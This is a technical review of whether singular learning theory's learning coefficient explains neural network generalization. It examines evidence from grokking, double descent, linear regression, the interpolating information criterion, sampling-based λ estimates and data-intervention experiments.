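### Learning coefficients during grokking

Grokking allows a fairer comparison, because the same network first memorizes its training data and later generalizes. Panickssery and Vaintrob tracked their estimate of the learning coefficient during training and thought it reflected the shift to generalization. A reader objected that the estimate only rose more steeply at that point, which the falling training loss could explain.

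*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Ben Cullen and colleagues, gives clearer evidence. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input, on addition modulo 53, and averaged the results over 100 random starts. Training accuracy reached its maximum early. The estimated λ then rose to a peak and fell while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. Training accuracy barely changed during the fall, so a better fit to the training data is a less likely explanation for it. The total curvature of the loss followed λ until the network had generalized, then rose while λ kept falling. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the penalty on large weights was still simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the remaining directions.

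The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive support their measurements less than they seem to. For a generic solution that generalizes, they derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units. This gives 80,896 for the network above, just below d/2, which is 81,408. For a memorizing solution, they assume that the first layer stays frozen at its random starting weights, and find that λ is at most pK/2, or 27,136. Taken literally, the formulas give the generalizing network a λ at least 2.9 times as high as the memorizing one. The order reverses only if the generalizing network effectively uses at most 343 of its 1,024 units, or fewer if the memorizing solution's λ is below its upper bound. Cullen and colleagues allow for such solutions and describe their formula as a generic reference value. The claim that generalizing solutions have a lower λ therefore depends on the measured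 curves.

The measured λ of the final networks also grew in proportion to their width, although all of them eventually generalized. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks, it grew much more slowly than network size. The theorems on spare ReLU units limit the smallest λ available to a wide network, but gradient descent may find a solution with a larger one. Cullen and colleagues conclude that their wide networks were not small networks with redundant units added. If so, a low λ that doesn't depend on width can't explain why these networks generalize.

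*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tried to predict how long grokking takes. It borrowed the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with an energy, and replaced that energy with the change in free energy between the memorizing and the generalizing network. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 53, and 168 of the networks grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the waiting time varied with the change in free energy with the slope he expected, but this explained little of the variation in waiting times. The direction of the slope is also hard to interpret, because his formula for the change in free energy has the opposite sign to his description of it.

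A more basic difficulty is that the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada leaves estimating that barrier to future work. When he repeated the test on 60 small superposition models, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

In a footnote, Lakkapragada reports the opposite result on a task of fitting sine waves. A wide ReLU network meant to memorize had a lower estimated λ than a linear model built from sine waves, which was meant to generalize. He considers this unsurprising because the wide network is so degenerate. The result doesn't contradict the grokking curves, since it compares two different models, but it shows that we can't identify the network that generalizes just by finding the lowest λ across architectures.

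### Why training sometimes memorizes anyway

In a comment under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Vaintrob argued that the difference between SGD and sampling from the posterior matters much more than many people realize. His example was modular addition, where networks that can generalize sometimes memorize instead. He thought nobody could explain this without understanding how different SGD and sampling are. The reply was that a memorizing solution also has some posterior probability, so even a Bayesian sampler would find it occasionally. The useful question is whether SGD finds it more often than the theory predicts.

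The estimates above suggest that it might. Training on 40% of the pairs for p = 53 gives about 1,124 examples. If memorizing each example adds one unit of effective dimension, the memorizing solution has an effective dimension of 1,124, compared with 424 for the generalizing solution, so the difference in λ is 350. Leaving out constants, the posterior odds against memorizing are then 1,124³⁵⁰ to one, and a Bayesian sampler would practically never memorize. In Lakkapragada's experiment, 332 of the 500 networks didn't grok. Some may only have needed more training or may have failed to fit the data at all, but if even a few had settled on memorizing, these odds would be badly wrong for SGD. The constants could also be large, so the calculation isn't decisive.

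*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Vaintrob's discussion with a researcher called Kaarel, explains why memorization tends to come first. A circuit that stores one example takes roughly one effective dimension, so a random search finds it quickly. A generalizing circuit lowers the loss more efficiently once it is complete, but contributes little to the gradient early in training. This explanation is about how easily training reaches a solution, whereas λ describes how much volume surrounds it. Vaintrob's later post, *the memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, uses a learning coefficient at a chosen precision to order the parts of a network from memorizing to generalizing.

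The learning rate also affects whether a network memorizes or generalizes. In Vaintrob's experiments with Panickssery, networks were more likely to get stuck memorizing when the learning rate was small, even with more training to compensate. They were also more likely to get stuck when trained with plain SGD instead of Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Tian finds the opposite effect of learning rate near the boundary between memorizing and generalizing, where a small learning rate keeps the network moving toward the generalizing solution and a large one leads it to memorize. The two results come from different networks and training methods, so both could be right. But a given solution has the same λ at every learning rate, so λ alone could not have predicted either result.

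## Double descent and benign overfitting

Most real datasets have a clear pattern and some noise in their labels. A model that fits such data exactly has also fitted the noise, yet large models often predict well anyway. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In a related phenomenon called double descent, test error first falls as a model gets larger, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data, and then falls again.

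Both patterns occur in linear regression, which can be a regular model with no degeneracy at all.

### When the peak appears

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, described the double descent curve and reported it for a wide range of models and datasets. According to Wilson, the models included random forests, random feature models and two-layer networks. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces similar observations back to work by Opper in 1995.

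In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors demonstrated double descent in modern deep networks. Johannsen notes that they varied both the size of the model and the number of training epochs (passes through the data), and that the error could peak as either increased. They also found that more data can worsen performance. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes their comparison of medium-sized models trained for the same large number of epochs, in which a model with less data sometimes did better. In all these cases, the peak appears where training can only just fit the data.

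Label noise makes the peak much more visible. The curves in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) come from ResNet-18 image networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that adding wrong labels strengthened the peak and moved it towards larger models, but that the peak is not universal in deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that we no longer expect the peak with early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. The peak therefore matters less in practice than the second descent, where very large models predict well.

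### A double descent curve in linear regression

Suppose we have 100 training examples and a linear model with d inputs and one weight per input. Ten of the inputs are strong, each with variance one. The rest are weak, with equal variances that add up to ten however many there are. The true function uses only the strong inputs, and its output and the noise each have variance one.

With fewer than 100 weights, we fit by least squares. With more, we take the minimum-norm exact fit, which gradient descent reaches from zero. For Gaussian inputs and d below n, the average squared error due to noise is d/(n − d − 1). When d is above n, the noisy-label version of Canatar and colleagues' kernel regression formula approximates this error. In the table, we halve the errors to convert them to nats. The last column shows the effect of a penalty on large weights.

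| Parameters d | λ/n | Error of the unpenalized fit | Error with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 90 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| 210 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1,010 | 5.05 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| 10,010 | 50.05 | 0.054 | 0.055 |

With exactly 100 parameters, the average error is infinite. Only one setting of the weights then fits the data, and it must fit all the noise too. Some combination of inputs usually varies very little among the training examples. If that combination has size 0.01, using it to fit noise of size 1 takes a weight of 100, which ruins predictions on new inputs.

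Adding 10,000 weak inputs lets the model fit the noise with thousands of small weights. On a new example the weak inputs take different values, and their contributions mostly cancel. The model with 10,010 parameters fits 100 noisy labels exactly and still predicts about as well as least squares on the ten inputs that matter.

### The conditions for benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm fit is nearly as good as the best possible prediction. Their conditions depend on the eigenvalues η₁ ≥ η₂ ≥ … of the input covariance, which are the variances of the inputs along independent directions. If we set aside the k largest, two effective ranks describe the remaining tail:

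rₖ = (ηₖ₊₁ + ηₖ₊₂ + …) / ηₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (ηₖ₊₁ + ηₖ₊₂ + …)² / (ηₖ₊₁² + ηₖ₊₂² + …)

Both effective ranks equal the number of directions in the tail if those directions all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. Up to constants, the noise adds σ²·(k*/n + n/R) to the squared error, where σ² is the noise variance and R is the second effective rank at k*. The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights, and the second is the error from fitting noise with the tail directions. Preserving the signal also requires r₀/n to be small. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all go to zero as n grows.

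In the model with 10,010 parameters, r₀ is (10 + 10)/1 = 20, well below n. Setting aside the ten strong inputs leaves 10,000 equal ones, so k* = 10 and R = 10,000 if we take the constant as one. The three ratios r₀/n, k*/n and n/R are then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. With only 200 weak inputs, n/R is 0.5, and the noise does about ten times as much harm. If the strong inputs and the total variance stay the same while the number of weak inputs grows like n², all three ratios go to zero.

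Bartlett and colleagues conclude that overparameterization is essential for benign overfitting in this setting, because the number of unimportant directions has to be far larger than n. They also find that benign overfitting occurs for a much narrower range of distributions when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions. For example, if ηᵢ = 1/i², then rₖ is about k, so k* grows in proportion to n and k*/n doesn't go to zero. In this case, the kernel formula gives a squared error of about σ² from noise, however many examples we collect.

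The choice of norm matters too. If 1,000 inputs all have the same variance and we have 100 examples, the minimum-norm fit recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, instead favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, cite a result that the error of this fit is of order σ²/log(d/n) if the inputs are Gaussian with equal variances and the true weights are suitably sparse. The error goes to zero as d/n grows, but very slowly, since halving it requires squaring d/n. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting with the ℓ1 norm is benign can be very different for non-Gaussian inputs.

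### Good generalization without degeneracy

Every model in the table is regular because its Fisher information matrix is the input covariance, which is invertible. Its λ is therefore d/2 whatever the true function is. As the number of parameters grows from 110 to 10,010, λ/n rises by a factor of about 90, while the actual error falls by about the same factor. As in the earlier kernel and polynomial examples, an overparameterized model can generalize without degeneracy.

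These models are not degenerate under Watanabe's definition, which uses the expected loss, because that loss rises in every direction here. The training loss, however, is flat in d − n directions when d is larger than n, and Hu and Hodgkinson describe overparameterized regressions as singular in this sense. If we compute λ from the training loss, which rises quadratically in exactly n directions at every exact fit, we get λ = n/2. Then λ/n = 0.5 for all four overparameterized models, although their errors range from 5.0 to 0.054 nats. Neither version of λ can explain why the largest model does best.

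This doesn't refute any of Watanabe's theorems, because λ/n doesn't apply when n is below d. The (d/2)·log n penalty assumes that the posterior has narrowed in every direction. With 100 examples, the posterior of a linear model can narrow in at most 100 directions and stays as wide as the prior in the others. For a Gaussian prior with variance τ on each weight, the part of the free energy that replaces (d/2)·log n is exactly

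½·Σ log(1 + τ·sⱼ),

where the sⱼ are the nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and X is the matrix of training inputs with one row per example. When n is much larger than d, there are d of these eigenvalues, each growing in proportion to n, and the sum grows like (d/2)·log n. When n is smaller than d, there are at most n. For the model with 10,010 parameters and τ = 0.1, the sum comes to about 43 nats, while (d/2)·log n is about 23,000.

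The largest models in this example generalize because of a preference for small weights and a large gap between the strong and weak inputs. Real networks might still generalize because of degeneracy, but supporters can't argue for that explanation by claiming that no other is possible.

### Does singular learning theory predict the peak?

The peak in the table depends on how d compares with n. But λ doesn't depend on n, and λ/n rises linearly as we add parameters, so it has no peak at d = n. The formula also fails to predict the peak that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* studies, which appears when the model stays fixed and the amount of data changes. With 100 inputs of equal variance and unit noise, going from 50 to 90 examples raises the error due to noise from about 0.5 to 5 nats, while λ/n falls from 1.0 to 0.56.

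Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian average, whereas the double descent peak appears mainly in point estimates. If the truth is drawn from the learner's own prior, the average loss of the Bayesian's next prediction never rises with more data, because extra information can't make the next example less predictable on average. This holds for every n and every model, regular or singular.

The last column of the table shows something similar for one fixed truth. The fit there includes a penalty of ten times the sum of the squared weights, and its error never rises above about 0.16 nats. This penalized fit is also the mean prediction of a Bayesian whose prior gives each weight a variance of 0.1. If we made that prior very wide, the mean prediction would approach the unpenalized fit and its peak would return. Averaging alone therefore doesn't remove the peak from the mean prediction, and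 the prior has to suit the problem. Both priors give the same λ, so the theory's leading term doesn't distinguish the learner with a peak from the one without.

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse nonetheless writes that he would not be very surprised if the theory gave a good account of double descent or grokking. He thinks it is well suited to studying sudden changes in what a network learns, which are hard to study through the parameter-function map alone. Double descent over training epochs seems the most natural candidate for such an account, because the network may be moving from one solution to another with a different λ.

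A commenter under his post went further and guessed that neural networks are especially prone to double descent because λ varies so widely among their solutions. That may be true of networks, but it can't be the general cause of double descent, since linear regression has a very sharp peak even though its λ is the same for every true distribution.

### The interpolating information criterion

When Skalse raised the problem of unlimited data, Murfet suggested that two papers by his colleague Liam Hodgkinson might suit him better than singular learning theory. In the first, *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) ask how to compare models that all fit the training data exactly. BIC does not help with this, and they point out that the alternatives based on singular learning theory also rely on a large sample size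 n.

They start from the same marginal likelihood as Watanabe but take different limits. First they let the assumed noise go to zero, which confines the posterior to weights that fit the data exactly. Then they concentrate the prior until only the exact fit with the highest prior density remains. The numbers of examples and parameters stay fixed.

For linear regression, we can derive the result in a few lines. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance τ, the vector of training outputs y is Gaussian with covariance τXXᵀ. This replaces an integral over d weights by a density in n dimensions, a step that Hodgkinson and colleagues call Bayesian duality. Let w* be the minimum-norm fit. Minus the logarithm of the density at y is

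(n/2)·log(2πτ) + ½·log det(XXᵀ) + ‖w*‖²/(2τ).

The best value of τ is ‖w*‖²/n. Inserting it, multiplying by 2/n and dropping constants gives the interpolating information criterion, or IIC:

IIC = 2·log ‖w*‖ + (1/n)·log det(XXᵀ) − log n.

Lower values are better. The first term favours fits with small weights, and the second measures how sharply the training loss rises around the solution. If we double all the inputs, the weights halve, and the changes in the two terms cancel. The next table gives approximate values for the overparameterized models above.

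| Parameters | 2·log ‖w*‖ | (1/n)·log det(XXᵀ) | IIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 4.52 | 1.86 | 1.78 |
| 210 | 2.86 | 2.29 | 0.55 |
| 1,010 | 2.39 | 2.50 | 0.28 |
| 10,010 | 2.31 | 2.53 | 0.24 |

The criterion ranks the four models correctly, unlike λ/n. Larger models have slightly sharper solutions but can fit the data with smaller weights, and the smaller weights have the stronger effect.

The general version, for nonlinear models with N training outputs, is

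IIC = log log [π(w₀)/π(w*)] + (1/N)·log det(JJᵀ) + (1/N)·log C − log N.

Here π is the prior density, w₀ is the point where it is highest, and w* is the exact fit with the highest prior density. J contains the derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, and C compares the curvature of the log prior at w*, along the set of exact fits, with its curvature at w₀.

Watanabe's formula keeps the term that grows with log n and includes the prior's effect in the bounded remainder, whereas the prior supplies the first term of the IIC. The IIC also requires J to have full rank, so that small changes in the weights can adjust every training output independently. The λ computed from the training loss is then N/2 at every exact fit, so the solutions differ only in terms that λ doesn't measure. The derivation assumes smooth models, which formally excludes ReLU networks, and doesn't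 cover the usual log loss for classification.

### How well the criterion works

Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the linear version on random samples of 1,000 MNIST images, using random sinusoidal functions of the pixel values as inputs and averaging the results over 100 such samples. Outside the critical region around n = d, BIC for the smaller models and IIC for the larger ones together followed a double descent curve. The test therefore supports the IIC as an explanation of the second descent but not of the peak.

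They also suggest why the second descent happens. If the prior variance of each weight shrinks like 1/d, the prior over training outputs concentrates as d grows, much as a likelihood concentrates as n grows. The marginal likelihood can then increase with the number of parameters. They cite an earlier result that, for certain Gaussian process models with n fixed, the marginal likelihood increases steadily with the number of parameters once the prior is tuned.

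Hu and Hodgkinson extended the criterion to other norms and tested it on eight datasets, again with random waves as inputs. For the ordinary norm, the rank correlation between IIC and test error was 0.80 on a set of facial temperature measurements, 0.98 on one set of handwritten digits and 1.00 on the other six datasets. These figures are less impressive than they look, because IIC usually falls as the model grows in the range Hu and Hodgkinson studied. If test error falls too, any quantity that decreases with size will have a nearly perfect rank correlation with it.

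Their comparison using polynomial inputs is a better test, where test error need not fall again as models grow. In that case, the IIC stopped falling steadily and followed the test error instead. They call their results far from conclusive. The criterion also breaks down for large models when it uses an ℓp norm with p above 2. With the ℓ3 norm, for instance, it requires d to be at most 3n.

*A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023), the second paper that Murfet mentioned, connects the IIC to test error through an approximate upper bound on the expected loss. The bound rises with the IIC and with a term for the noise in the data. For the model with 10,010 parameters, the bound on the squared error is more than 2.4 without the smaller correction terms. The model's actual error, including unavoidable noise, is about 1.1,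 and always predicting zero gives an error of 2. The bound may help to rank models, but in this case it doesn't guarantee that the model does better than always predicting zero.

For neural networks, the main difficulty is the prior. Hodgkinson and colleagues treat it as a summary of everything that determines which exact fit the network reaches in training, including the optimizer and the starting weights, and leave its form to future research. We can always find a prior that selects a given solution, such as one that peaks there. So unless we can work out a network's implicit prior without first looking at where training ended, the criterion doesn't explain why the network generalizes.

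## Whether measured learning coefficients track test error

If degeneracy is why large networks generalize, then among networks that fit their training data equally well, those with a lower λ should do better on new data. Muta and Imaizumi write that earlier work had linked the local learning coefficient to generalization only through experiments, and their own bound doesn't yet explain how trained networks end up near good solutions. The case that λ predicts generalization therefore depends on measurements.

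### Estimating λ by noisy sampling

Nobody can calculate λ on paper for a large trained network, so researchers disturb its weights and see how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights w* and take many small steps. Each step follows the gradient on a batch of examples, adds Gaussian noise and pulls the weights back towards w* with a strength γ. The weights visited along the way approximate a posterior around w* at inverse temperature β, and the estimate is

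λ̂ = nβ·(average loss at the visited weights − loss at w*).

This works because the excess loss under such a posterior averages λ/(nβ) if the volume of parameter settings within t of the minimum loss grows like t^λ. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n.

The sampler may not run long enough to cover the region around w*, or it may leave that region. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ has to be weak enough for the sampler to cover the whole basin but strong enough to keep it out of neighbouring ones. The sampler also visits points with fairly high loss. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so around a solution with λ = 5,000 the average excess loss is about 1.1 nats. That is nearly half the loss from guessing among ten classes, so the sampled region is hardly a small neighbourhood of the solution.

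The choice of γ can change what the estimate measures. Suppose that the loss is an ordinary quadratic bowl with curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on. The average then has an exact value,

λ̂ = ½·Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ/(nβ)).

This is half of MacKay's effective dimension, an older measure that Muta and Imaizumi also discuss. The effective dimension counts a direction fully only if its curvature is well above a threshold, here γ/(nβ). A regular model with many gently curved directions therefore gets a low λ̂ even though none of its directions is degenerate.

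The pull towards w* also depends on the choice of coordinates. In their bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500, which puts the threshold at 5. Rescaling the weights of the ReLU unit from an earlier section raises its curvature from 2 to 100. At that threshold, the rescaling would raise λ̂ from 0.14 to 0.48, although the true λ is ½ in both cases. Lau and colleagues report an experiment that confirmed the expected invariance under rescaling, so the problem need not arise when γ is small enough.

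The main check of the sampler used deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the exact λ. The estimates were accurate across the whole range, both at exact solutions and at solutions found by SGD. This is good evidence that the sampler works at scale. But λ in a linear network is half the number of conditions on a solution, so the check mostly tests whether the sampler counts free directions correctly. It is weaker evidence that the sampler can measure the higher-order flatness that nonlinear networks may have.

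### Learning curves in small models

A direct test of the λ/n prediction is to plot test error against 1/n and compare the slope with an independently obtained λ. The prediction held for Watanabe's linear networks, where measured Bayes errors were within 5% of λ/n. Those networks could represent the truth exactly, the test data came from the training distribution, and λ was derived algebraically.

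Murfet and colleagues also measured learning-curve slopes in the small ReLU networks described earlier. But those slopes come from the test errors, so they can't confirm the λ/n prediction without an independent value of λ. The known upper bounds for ReLU networks don't provide a useful value here, because they are close to d/2 when the data come from networks of the same design as the learners, as they did in these experiments.

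### Optimizer settings and ResNet-18

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, an image network with about eleven million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They varied learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much of the previous step the optimizer carries into the next) one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each raised test accuracy and lowered λ̂. A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered λ̂. Most of the networks reached nearly zero training loss, so their training losses were almost the same.

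*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes from work of this kind that the local learning coefficient can reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training losses. That is a fair summary, but it is a weaker claim than saying the coefficient predicts test error.

The optimizer settings could have affected λ̂ and test accuracy separately. A network trained with large, noisy steps can only settle where such steps don't raise the loss much. The estimator adds noise and measures how much the loss rises, so we would expect λ̂ to be lower for such a network even if λ had nothing to do with generalization. In Johannsen's experiments, smaller batches lowered both test error and the curvature in the sharpest direction, so this pattern doesn't favour λ over sharpness.

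The training losses may also differ too much. With nβ at about 4,600, an error of 0.001 nats in the measured loss changes λ̂ by 4.6. Once a classifier labels every training image correctly, larger weights usually lower the loss further, so training may never reach a minimum.

The one-weight classifier with loss log(1 + e^(−w)) shows how this can distort the estimate. If training stops at w = 5 and we sample with γ = 100, the weight drifts upwards, the loss falls and λ̂ is about −6.6, although λ is a volume exponent and cannot be negative. At w = 15, λ̂ is almost zero. The classifier gives the same labels at both settings, so a difference in confidence alone can change the estimate. Lau and colleagues recommend only relative comparisons between ResNets, because the networks' true λ is unknown.

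There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the learning coefficient λ tracks test error. In Watanabe's formulas, the gap between test and training error is 2ν/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, so if two networks have the same training loss, their test losses should differ according to ν rather than λ. The two constants can differ in a neural network. The sampler could estimate ν from the same run by recording how much each example's loss varies.

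### Compression

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* gives a theoretical reason to expect λ to limit compression. Suppose that a sender describes a dataset in two parts, first a distribution from the model and then the data encoded with it. The paper proves that some code of this kind needs only

λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a bounded term

more nats than a code based on the true distribution. The proof assumes a realizable truth, independent examples and probabilities that stay above some positive minimum.

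In the experiments, the team used a different kind of compression. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to a uniform grid, and made the grid coarser until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ needed a finer grid to stay within that increase. After the team excluded some checkpoints, linear fits to this relation had an R² of 0.98.

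The paper connects the two parts with an informal argument. If a grid cell can have no more volume than the region of acceptable loss, a loss tolerance of ε requires about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. At ε = 0.5 that is λ/d bits, which is never more than half a bit. But even the coarsest grid in the experiment has three values per weight, or about 1.6 bits. The formula therefore can't account for the absolute number of bits, and the terms it leaves out must matter a great deal.

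Comparing volumes also ignores shape. In a model with two weights and K = w₁², for example, w₂ is free. At ε = 0.0001 the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, but w₁ needs about 6.6 and w₂ needs none. A uniform grid has to give each weight 6.6 bits, so it saves no bits on w₂.

In a quadratic bowl, rounding to a grid of spacing g raises the loss by about g²/24 times the total curvature, on average. The total curvature also determines λ̂ when γ is large, because each term in the earlier sum is then nearly proportional to hᵢ. The two measurements could therefore agree because both depend on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. λ̂ would still be useful, but the agreement would not be evidence of singularities. A loss increase of 0.5 may well be too large for the quadratic approximation, so this explanation is possible but not established.

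The Pythia results also don't test whether a low λ goes with good predictions, because the models differed in training loss. λ̂ rose during each training run, and language models usually predict new text better as training continues, so within a run the better models probably had the higher λ̂. The free energy formula allows this, since a lower loss can outweigh a higher λ. We therefore can't use λ̂ to rank models by quality without also accounting for their losses.

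### Changing the data to change λ

Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment comes closest to testing cause and effect. Small transformers trained on 200,000 strings of up to 40 brackets learn either to check nesting or only to count brackets. The training data leave out every string on which these two algorithms disagree, so both fit the data perfectly. The models are then tested on the excluded strings, which are unbalanced but contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

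Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training strings affected λ̂ in 30 trained networks. For networks that check nesting, properly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ̂ most. For networks that count brackets, the interpretable examples were strings whose opening and closing counts differed by two, with a running total (opening minus closing) that was mostly negative. They built one new dataset around each type, replacing 36,600 of the original negative examples in the first and 67,100 in the second, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

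| Training data | Estimated λ compared with the original data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| "Almost nested" strings added | Much higher for nesting networks, about the same for counting ones | 0.004 |
| "Almost equal" strings added | Lower for both, especially nesting networks | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second change was supposed to raise λ̂ for counting networks. Instead, it lowered λ̂ for both kinds, but more for nesting networks, so the final shift was still in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their linear approximation may break down for changes this large.

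This is better evidence than the ResNet comparison because both algorithms fit the training data and the intervention came before the result. But changing the training strings changes more than λ. Training on "almost nested" strings may lead a network to check the final count, which would favour the counting algorithm even if λ played no role. The first dataset also contained many of these strings, although they are rare. Only about 500 in 100,000 random strings are "almost nested", compared with about 3,700 that are "almost equal". A useful control would add equally rare strings that leave the difference in λ̂ unchanged.

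The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the posterior formula. With n = 200,000 and equal losses, a difference of 1 in λ changes the odds between the algorithms by a factor of 200,000. Yet substantial numbers of networks trained on the original data learned each algorithm. If we treat the mean accuracy as the share of nesting networks, the rise from 0.310 to 0.497 roughly doubles their odds. Under the formula, that corresponds to a change of only 0.06 in the difference between the λ's. Either the two free energies happened to be almost equal, or random starting weights and the path of training matter more than the formula implies.

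The test strings come from outside the training distribution, so λ/n doesn't apply to them. Levine points out that an ordinary test set couldn't separate two such mechanisms. The experiment therefore tests whether λ helps determine which algorithm a network learns. It doesn't show that the algorithm with the lower λ is better, and on the "almost nested" data the favoured algorithm failed on nearly every excluded string.

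### Rival predictors and contrary results

Several results from earlier sections conflict with the rule that a lower λ means a lower test error. Muta and Imaizumi's linear solutions differ in λ but compute the same function, Cullen and colleagues' wider networks generalized despite a higher λ̂, and in Lakkapragada's sine-wave task the network meant to memorize had the lower λ̂. These comparisons involve different parameterizations, widths or model families, so they are stronger evidence against using λ as a universal predictor of test error than against using it within one architecture.

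Rescaling the weights can change sharpness and norms without changing the function, which is a known weakness of both as predictors of test error. Hessian rank doesn't have this problem, but in practice someone has to decide which small curvatures count as zero. In the grokking experiments, λ̂ kept falling after the network had generalized while the total curvature rose, which is some evidence that λ̂ contains information that curvature lacks. But this difference appeared after test accuracy had improved, so it doesn't show which of the two predicts test error better.

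*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tests whether a ratio from the theory of regular models predicts the gap between training and test loss. The ratio divides a measure of the noise in the gradients by a measure of the Fisher information. On a reduced version of MNIST, its rank correlations with the gap for four network designs were −0.46, −0.63, −0.19 and 0.28, where a good predictor would have a correlation close to 1. The ratio did better when parameters greatly outnumbered examples, the case in which networks behave most like kernel regression. A singular formula might succeed in the other cases, where the regular one failed, but showing this would require measuring λ̂ on the same networks.

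Local volume may be the most important alternative to λ̂ as a predictor of test error. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures it directly, using the change in the network's outputs instead of the loss. This method needs only a few samples and works far from a minimum. The volume at a given tolerance depends on both the constant c and the exponent λ. If volume predicts test error as well as λ̂ does, we don't need singularities to explain the result.

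### What a decisive experiment would look like

An experiment must first rule out the optimizer as a common cause of both the measured coefficients and the test error. One could train several hundred networks with the same design and settings but different random starting weights, and stop each at the same training loss. For every network, one would measure λ̂, ν, curvature, weight norm and local volume before checking its loss on new data from the same distribution. The theory predicts the size of the differences in test loss as well as their order. If Watanabe's formulas carry over to trained networks, then at equal training loss a difference of 500 in ν at n = 50,000 should change the test loss by 0.02 nats, and by half as much with twice the data. A difference in λ should affect the test loss only if ν also differs. If λ̂ and ν predict test loss no better than curvature or volume does,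 the singular part of the explanation adds nothing here.

A second experiment would test how λ affects which solution training finds. It needs a task with two known solutions that fit equally well, in a network small enough for someone to calculate both λ's by hand. If the λ's differ by ½, ten times as much data should multiply the odds in favour of the lower-λ solution by about 3.2, for example raising its share from a quarter of the networks to about half. With 100 networks at each sample size, that shift would be about four times its standard error. The number of training steps should stay fixed so more data doesn't also mean longer training.

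Repeating this at several sample sizes would help to separate the effect of singularities from that of volume in general. If the calculated difference of ½ predicts every shift, the exponent from algebraic geometry helps explain the shifts. If the shifts keep changing with n but still match volumes measured at tolerance 1/n, the thermodynamic reading is enough to explain them. If they match neither, something other than low λ leads SGD to one solution instead of the other.
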